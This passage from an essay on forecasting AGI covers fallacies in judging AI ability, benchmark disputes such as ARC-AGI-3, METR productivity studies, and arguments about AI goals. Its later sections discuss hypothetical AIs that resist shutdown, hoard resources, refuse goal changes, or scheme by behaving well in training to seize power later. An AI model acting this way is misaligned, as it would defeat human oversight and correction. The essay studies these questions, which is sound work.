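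Machines have improved less at some things that people find easy. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to handle objects with dexterity. Machines have improved more at conversation, which Mitchell listed in 2021 among the hardest challenges for them. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she wrote that chatbots can converse on seemingly any topic. Moravec's explanation fits this progress better than Mitchell's list, because language evolved more recently than sight and movement.

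Another fallacy Mitchell describes is treating the name of a program or test as evidence of what the program can do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics, and then believed that those parts understood something. He suggested that researchers call the same code "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same error in the names of tests. One "reading comprehension" dataset tested only a limited form of that skill, and programs could often find the answers through statistical patterns in the questions. But when a program beat people on it, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

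A medical program can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The Yale Review describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed rulers beside malignant lesions in the training pictures. Anyone who thought the network was recognising cancer would have been surprised by its mistakes on photographs without rulers.

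A program's words can also mislead people. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The tendency to think a program understands because it talks like someone who does became known as the ELIZA effect. Fluent language is good evidence that a person understands a subject, because people who don't can seldom talk about it well for long. A language model learns from text by many people who did understand their subjects, so its fluency is much weaker evidence.

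McDermott's warning about names has held up best of the four, and it also applies to belittling names. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". Both labels imply that a system that predicts words can do nothing more, which is the point in dispute. McDermott's remedy of giving the system a neutral name, such as G0034, and then finding out what it can do works here too.

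The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Many AI researchers have assumed that a computer with enough processing power and the right software could think as well as a person. Mitchell replies that human thought depends on the body. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts derive from physical experience. She also doubts that intelligence is separable from emotion and culture, so she rejects the idea of a superintelligence that pursues an absurd goal.

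This evidence is about how people think, and it can't show that a machine must think the same way. Ngo also finds the idea of embodied cognition unclear. If it means only that concepts must combine several senses, some AI models already connect images with words. If it means that thought needs perception and action, programs that play video games have both. Large AI systems without bodies have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so at least some demanding reasoning doesn't require a body. Mitchell still maintained in 2026 that AI systems' strange errors show that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. She may be right, but a system with a different internal model could still match people at most cognitive tasks.

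### When a failure has another cause

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always results from a lack of competence. The assumption is wrong when something other than the tested ability causes the failure. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to inspect the mark. An animal may fail because it cannot recognise itself or because it does not care about the mark.

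The way a researcher tests a language model can hide the model's abilities. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that models often do better by the second method. Answering the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from following grammatical rules.

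Comparisons between AI systems and people are misleading when the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

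A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a problem repeatedly before it answers. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. The model and its training were the same in both cases.

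Parts of a model can also interfere with one another. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Each network first memorised its training examples and then developed a general method. For a time it had both, and the memorised answers still caused errors on new sums. A tester at that stage would have concluded that the network could not add, although it already contained a general method for doing so.

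Critics may discount a model's success because the model did not work the way a human would. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A model that has only memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because the table is useless for any sum not in it. But a model that has learned a method that works for all sums can add, even if people use a different method. Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example we have by saying that it is a good place to start looking, but that competence should not require resembling it.

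### The letter-string dispute

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide what a failure means. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or exceeded average human performance on several kinds of new analogy problems. These included problems like this one: if ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.

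Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the ability was general by shuffling the alphabet. Suppose the new order begins Q, F, M, T, B, K. If QFM changes to QFB, then FMT should change to FMK, because the last letter moves forward two places each time. The models did worse on these puzzles, although the idea behind them was the same, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. The normal alphabet appears very often in the models' training text, so a model could have solved the original puzzles partly from familiarity.

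Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting. A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count unreliably unless they can run a program to do it. On this view, the models worked out the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the printed alphabet.

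The disagreement is partly about which skills are part of analogical reasoning. If counting is a separate skill, an experimenter could give the model a tool that only counts and see whether the errors disappear. Webb and colleagues would be right about the cause if they did, while any errors that remained would support Lewis and Mitchell's explanation. A defender of AI can always invent an excuse for a failure, so an excuse should be accepted only if someone can test it in this way.

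The cause of an AI system's failure matters for forecasting AGI because it affects how soon someone could fix it. Developers can give a model a counting tool in an afternoon, but if the model lacks the ability to reason, nobody may know how to add it. However, an ability that never shows in performance is useless to an employer who needs the work done. A system that could match people only under ideal conditions would not yet be AGI in any practical sense.

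Critics can also set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, a combination of anthropocentrism and confabulation: judging machines against a flattering picture of human thought. A critic may dismiss a model for relying on associations and shortcuts, forgetting that people do so too. Critics can guard against this by giving people the same test. Researchers at Apple, for example, found that language models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when an irrelevant detail was added. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. The mistakes show that the models were unreliable, but we can't call such mistakes inhuman without knowing how often schoolchildren make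 them.

### When a solved task stops counting

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency called the AI effect. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Many people considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. Someone who dismisses every task that AI has solved will always conclude that AI has achieved nothing important, so evidence of progress can't change their estimate of how close AGI is.

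However, some revisions are justified. Everyone who played chess at Deep Blue's level could also hold a conversation and plan a journey, so it was reasonable to expect that a machine would need broad intelligence to play that well. Deep Blue showed that chess does not require it. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them AGI. In people, a talent for such puzzles may go with other abilities, but nobody can assume that it does in a machine.

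Tests made for people also rely on the test-taker not having memorised much of the internet. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems or very similar ones, so it was reasonable to discount its score on them.

A critic with a fair reason to revise a test can name the flaw without mentioning that a machine has passed. For example, the answers may have been online. Saying that the test "turned out not to need real intelligence" doesn't explain the result unless the critic also says how the machine passed without it. Ideally, critics would say in advance what result would count. The same standard should apply to enthusiasts, who can also praise a test until their favourite model fails it.

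### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid both memorised answers and moving standards. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge and most people find them manageable, but AI systems did badly on them for years. By 2026 they had caught up. ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model.

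The foundation that runs the tests released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at launch was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

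AI systems failed the test almost completely in March, but their scores rose over the next six months. The early failure then looked like very weak evidence that they lacked some basic capacity to learn and that AGI was therefore far away. The higher scores also don't show that AI learned to do everything people do when they face a new situation. The companies knew what kind of test it was and could have trained their models on similar games, which would raise their scores more than their general ability to learn.

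GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, when the foundation ran the same model in a different set-up. That set-up used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), a report by the news site The Next Web, attributes the gap between the scores to the surrounding software, not to progress over time. OpenAI says the model "saturates" the test, meaning there is almost nothing left to gain. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others.

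The two scores are useful for different purposes. Models should be compared in the same set-up to find out whether one has improved on another. But someone who wants to know what a company could sell tomorrow should let the model use every aid the company can supply, just as an examiner testing what an engineer can do at work should allow a calculator. The low score alone would lead people into auxiliary oversight, because better handling of information was enough to remove most of the failures. The high score would mislead anyone who expected the same result on other tasks, for which no company has designed suitable aids.

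The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Chollet had said before these results that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, so the foundation's position is not necessarily an example of the AI effect. Under that rule, replacing a solved test with a new one is part of the method. But the rule is biased because it considers only human strengths. A machine that did nearly all valuable intellectual work could fail to qualify because of a few odd gaps.

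### Is there one scale of intelligence?

People who ask how close AI is to AGI often imagine intelligence as a line, with mice near the bottom, people further up and superintelligence beyond them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used such a line to argue that a village idiot and Einstein are much closer together than people think. The two have almost the same brain, and the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to either. AI might therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's very quickly. Someone who expects AI to spend decades crossing the human range is judging that range by how large it looks to humans.

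Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there are a great many goals and environments. Placing a system on a single scale would require listing the kinds of task, scoring the system on each, and deciding how much each kind matters. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary.

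Whether an AI system counts as more intelligent than a person can depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a person scores 50 out of 100 in each of mathematics, writing and handling objects, while an AI system scores 95, 80 and 10. If the three abilities count equally, the AI averages about 62 and ranks as more intelligent than the person, who averages 50. If handling objects counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, the same scores give the AI an average of 41, and the person ranks as more intelligent.

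Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. They warn sceptics not to infer from a bizarre mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, and enthusiasts not to infer broad ability from an excellent score on one kind of test. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers making such mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics have taken the mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody considers this proof that humans lack intelligence.

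The argument against a single scale goes too far in treating human abilities as largely separate, a view it takes from the psychologist Howard Gardner. A large body of research finds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models that lead on one benchmark also often lead on others. Where abilities rise together, an average loses less information and the exact weights matter less. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, ranking them requires no weights. A superintelligence, far better than people at virtually everything, would outrank them under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, but their argument about weights doesn't show that it is impossible.

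Their objection is a bigger problem for the definition of AGI as a system that matches people at *most* cognitive tasks. The number of tasks a system has mastered depends on how someone divides them up. Arithmetic could count as one task or as a thousand. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Mitchell calls the same unevenness "jagged intelligence" in The Yale Review. A person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can almost certainly solve easy ones, but an AI system may not. It may also answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. Mitchell infers that benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in jobs, because a job consists of connected tasks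 in changing circumstances, and a worker has to understand how the tasks fit together.

Uneven ability makes it easy to misjudge the distance to AGI in either direction. A system reaches AGI only when enough of its weak abilities have caught up, so people who judge by its best results will expect AGI too soon. People who judge by its worst results may expect it too late, since weak abilities can improve quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. They may also overlook what an uneven system can already do. A system that was superhuman at AI research would matter a great deal even if it could not do simple physical tasks such as folding a shirt. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that anyone who waits for AI to behave like an ordinary person before expecting superintelligence could be caught off guard.

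### Impressions from personal use

Most people form their view of AI by using it rather than by reading benchmark results. Users rarely learn how long the same work would have taken without AI, so even months of use rarely give them the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition.

METR supplied that feedback in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or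 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The programmers expected that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take an average of 76 minutes with it. After the study they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Economists and machine-learning researchers had been even more optimistic than the programmers, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

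The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks really took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they knew which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about how AI affected their speed, and using it for weeks hardly changed their minds. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease.

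The slowdown is easy to overinterpret. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old, averaged more than a million lines of code, and set high standards for contributions. AI would probably help more with a new project or unfamiliar code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which suggests a reliability problem that later models might solve. Preliminary trials also suggested that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests. With only 16 people, the estimate was also imprecise, and its 95% interval ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown.

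METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect and a small slowdown. METR still believes that AI probably sped these programmers up, and by more than these estimates.

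The reason is that people who valued AI most tended to stay out of the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept a tedious task. METR called the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

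The 19% slowdown is one result from early-2025 models on unusually difficult work, so it is a mistake to cite it as a measure of what AI in general can do now. But the trial also found that people cannot tell how much AI helps them. That finding does not depend on how good the tools were, and it gives reason to doubt the much larger gains people have reported since.

In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an attractive interactive data display in an hour, when it wouldn't have been worth the week it would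 take without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR tentatively suggests that this made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. An analysis of records from seven of its technical staff, also by METR (2026), estimated that AI had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Its author considers this a soft upper bound and thinks the staff's productivity rose by substantially less, because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't create ten times as much value.

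Seven survey respondents claimed in their answers to at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

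## Do intuitions about what an AGI would want mislead?

Predicting what an AGI would do requires some idea of its aims as well as its abilities. People usually guess another mind's aims by imagining themselves in its place. This works well enough with other humans, and it comes so easily that people also do it with machines. It can make an AGI seem vengeful, ambitious or kind.

### Why people expect human motives

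Yudkowsky gives a well-known warning against this habit in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006 draft, published as a chapter in 2008). He argues that in a sexually reproducing species, if an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about 1 in 1,024 individuals has all ten. A complex adaptation can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone carries its parts, which is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so asking "what would I do?" was a good way to predict it.

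An AI need not share any of this machinery. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny circle, and suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. In the film *The Matrix*, the program Agent Smith is impassive at first but later shows disgust at humanity, with the human facial expression. In Yudkowsky's view, a real AI would not feel disgust or resentment unless something in its construction had produced them.

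The same argument counts against the comforting idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that it ought to be kind. Yudkowsky urges readers not to look for reasons why any powerful mind would be friendly. Many biologists before the 1960s expected natural selection to produce results that people would find agreeable, such as animals that limit their own breeding for the good of the species. They were wrong, because natural selection doesn't favor traits for being agreeable to people. Understanding others often leads people to be kind, but most people start with some sympathy, and a swindler who lacks it can use the same understanding to cheat people.

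Yudkowsky also describes the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to infer an AI's intentions from its abilities. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. People do make this inference when they argue that AI would destroy humanity, or cure diseases, because it could.

A 1996 experiment suggests that people can believe a nonhuman mind lacks human limits and still reason as if it had them. Barrett and Keil found that people who firmly believed God could attend to many events at once retold stories as if God dealt with them one at a time. Others made the same mistake, though less often, when the stories were about an all-seeing computer called Uncomp. The experiment tested assumptions about attention and location, so it is only indirect evidence that people also project motives.

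The size of Yudkowsky's map shows that an AI could have almost any aims, but not which aims AI developers will produce. Similarly, a locksmith could cut billions of different keys, but he cuts the ones that fit his customers' doors.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Steven Pinker argues that fears of an AGI takeover are misplaced because they anthropomorphize AGI. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that takeover stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thinks the goal itself comes from elsewhere.

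In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, any more than horns do. They think people tend to link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win dominance. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and conclude that even in the worst case robots will remain under human command.

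Both sides of this dispute accept that intelligence does not determine goals, a premise Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from it that an AGI would have no reason to seize power, while Bostrom concludes that nobody can rely on an AGI to want what people want. The premise alone supports neither conclusion. It rules out intelligence as the source of ambition, but an AI could acquire ambition in another way.

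According to Futurism, LeCun has since written that evolution hardwired people for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. He added that political and business leaders are comfortable directing staff who are cleverer than they are. But leaders can usually rely on their staff to want a salary and to fear dismissal. Giving an AI dependable motives is the alignment problem, and LeCun's reassurance assumes that developers will solve it.

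In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that farm animals meet those conditions too, yet breeders made them docile. They argue that the more control intelligent agents have over selection, the less reason there is to expect selfishness. They accept that AI systems which "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

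The comparison with breeding is reassuring only if developers can see the trait they are selecting for. Breeders can see whether a dog bites, but developers can select only for good behaviour in tests, so a selfish system that behaved well in tests would also be selected.

### Many goals, the same means

The other reply to Pinker is that an AI could seek power as a means to another goal, even without instincts or natural selection. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom did in 2014. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum discussion of LeCun's remarks, observes that even animals often seek dominance to get something else, such as food or mates. Suppose an AI's only aim is to calculate digits of pi. It can calculate more with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and avoid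 shutdown, though it neither fears death nor enjoys power.

Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He concludes that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them, and he calls this instrumental convergence.

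In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow objects to the last step. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power often assume, without noticing, that power is worth pursuing for the AI because it would be useful to have.

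A common answer is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want to bear, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because for the system that calculates pi, the cost of acquiring a computer is the digits it could have calculated in the meantime, and a more capable system would lose fewer of them.

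An AI's desire for power may also be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. The risk therefore depends on how much an AI would care about human welfare, as well as on whether power would be useful to it. The comparison with states is less reassuring for an AI that doesn't care about human welfare.

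Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. Yudkowsky argues that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI could likewise refuse a change that conflicts with its current goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality, which is about choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI that let people change its goals would not be making a mistake, but it might still refuse.

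Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, identifies a gap earlier in the argument. The claim that resources promote almost any goal requires an account of what promoting a goal is. If anything that slightly raises the chance of success counts as promotion, resources promote nearly every goal, but often too weakly to give an agent much reason to act.

### What the paperclip story can establish

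Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist being switched off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It would want more metal, energy and factories, and eventually it would use the whole Earth, including the atoms in human bodies. It would do this without any hostility toward people, because they would be in its way and made of material it could use.

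Many readers object that such an intelligent machine would realise its designers never wanted this. It would, but knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too, just as a burglar knows that the householder wants to keep the television. The machine in the story understands its instructions, though people often assume it doesn't. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects both the idea that an AI would hate people and the idea that it would misread its orders. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends.

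If the paperclip story is coherent, it is a counterexample to the claim that great intelligence guarantees sensible aims, and it shows that an AI can be dangerous without malice. It can't establish how likely such an AI is, because it starts from the assumptions that the system has a single aim, that no number of paperclips is enough, and that nobody can stop it.

Gallow tells a contrasting story, in which an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk, so it does neither. Both stories are coherent, but their AIs have different kinds of goals. People who find the paperclip story obviously relevant to AGI are assuming that an AGI's goals would be open-ended, like making paperclips, and not limited, like fetching milk. Companies do want AI systems to take on large, open-ended projects,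 but such a project need not be the system's only concern.

### Counting possible goals

People often infer which goals an AI will probably have by counting the possible ones. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general form of this argument is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Applied to goals, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have a goal that is not.

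This inference relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because manufacturers make them fair. Elsewhere it gives contradictory answers. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. Those cubes have volumes below an eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely, only one cube in eight is that small. Nothing in the description of the factory indicates whether to treat lengths or volumes as equally likely.

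Goals are no easier to count. If every goal on a list is treated as equally likely, the chance of a helpful AI depends on how the goals are divided, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. Someone who lists only "helpful" and "unhelpful" gets 50%. Someone who lists helpfulness beside a thousand objects that an AI might want to maximise gets less than 0.1%. Splitting helpfulness into a hundred varieties on that longer list raises the chance to about 9%.

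Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random. He imagines an AI called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out, *W*, a random number *D*(*W*) for how much she would like it. The numbers are drawn from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. They are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) over all worlds, where *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

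If Sia has only two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the options are. With three or more, some acts have an advantage. An act with uncertain results mixes outcomes that Sia likes with ones she dislikes, so it is rarely her favourite or her least favourite. If the utilities of outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is σ for an act with one certain outcome, but only σ/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. Sia is therefore more likely to choose acts with more certain results. This hardly supports Bostrom's list, since the results of becoming more intelligent are difficult to predict.

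Sia also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and must either take that day's prize or wait. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she waits. This tendency can also lead her to risk her life. It would lead her to play Russian roulette if surviving the game gave her another choice and refusing to play did not.

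The third tendency is for Sia to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, after which she will choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she has a reason to keep her desires whenever she prefers *b*, which is half the time, and never has a reason to change them. But she might also care about the change itself. Then there are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three and changes them one time in three. Gallow counts the change as part of the result because real agents can care about how they reach a result. Some earlier mathematical work on convergence did not, which made the usual conclusions easier to reach.

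Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. He found no general tendency to acquire resources, develop technology or survive. But that result assumes that Sia's desires for different possible worlds are independent of each other. An agent that wants paperclips likes almost every world that contains a lot of them, and resources help it reach many of those worlds. Desires assigned independently at random would almost never follow this pattern. Gallow's result is therefore a good objection to inferring danger from complete ignorance of an AI's goals, but a poor guide to how an AI with a goal like making paperclips would behave. Gallow doubts that training would produce random desires, and he calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

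### Would training produce a schemer?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a counting argument to training in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve all of them. In that sense, there are more possible schemers than honest systems that do well, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

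Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply with a parody in which the argument that predicts schemers also predicts that neural networks only memorise. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Such networks learn to add numbers they have never seen. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit the 992 examples, the network would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 attempts, because there are 19,999 possible answers.

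It is easy to train a bad network on purpose. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same examples produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new ones. Belrose and Pope infer that training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the solutions of each kind is a poor way to predict which kind it will find. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

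Carlsmith answered that he relies on a looser argument. He argues that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so without evidence about what training favours, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compared this to guessing where a man named Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is the natural guess. We would learn little about Bob's taste in food from hearing that he once played golf, even though the town had far more cinemas than golf courses. Likewise, the fact that networks don't merely memorise need not mean that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than any count.

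He is right that success on new examples does not rule out scheming, because a schemer would also answer them correctly to avoid suspicion. But his comparison overstates the case for counting possible goals. Counting restaurants gives Chinese food a 91% chance, while counting cuisines gives it one in three. We prefer to count restaurants because a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants only if many people there like Chinese food, and Bob may well be one of them. The number of possible goals, however, does not depend on anyone's preferences or on anything that happens in training.

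Other defenders of the counting argument, in comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, would give more weight to simpler solutions, since training seems to favour them. This weighting correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But another commenter objected that the prediction then comes from the weighting, and counting the solutions contributes little. Nobody has yet measured how simple a schemer is. Its goal could be very short to describe, but it also has to reason about when to hide that goal.

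Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming at 0.1%. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't establish how likely scheming is, so their figure requires evidence that training avoids schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it saw a chance to escape. Such evidence is a reason to think scheming less likely, but it is hardly enough to justify an estimate as low as 0.1%.

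### Is training like natural selection?

Another argument that an AI would acquire the wrong goals compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a liking for sex and sweet food, which used to serve that end, rather than an overriding desire to leave descendants. People now use contraception and artificial sweeteners. Training an AI to do well on some measure could similarly produce a system that cares about things that were only correlated with doing well.

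Yudkowsky and Soares use this analogy to argue that AI systems built by anything like present methods would have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for offering an extended metaphor instead of evidence, and for presenting no theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair if the analogy is their main support for predicting human extinction. But researchers have tested the more modest claim that training can instil the wrong goal.

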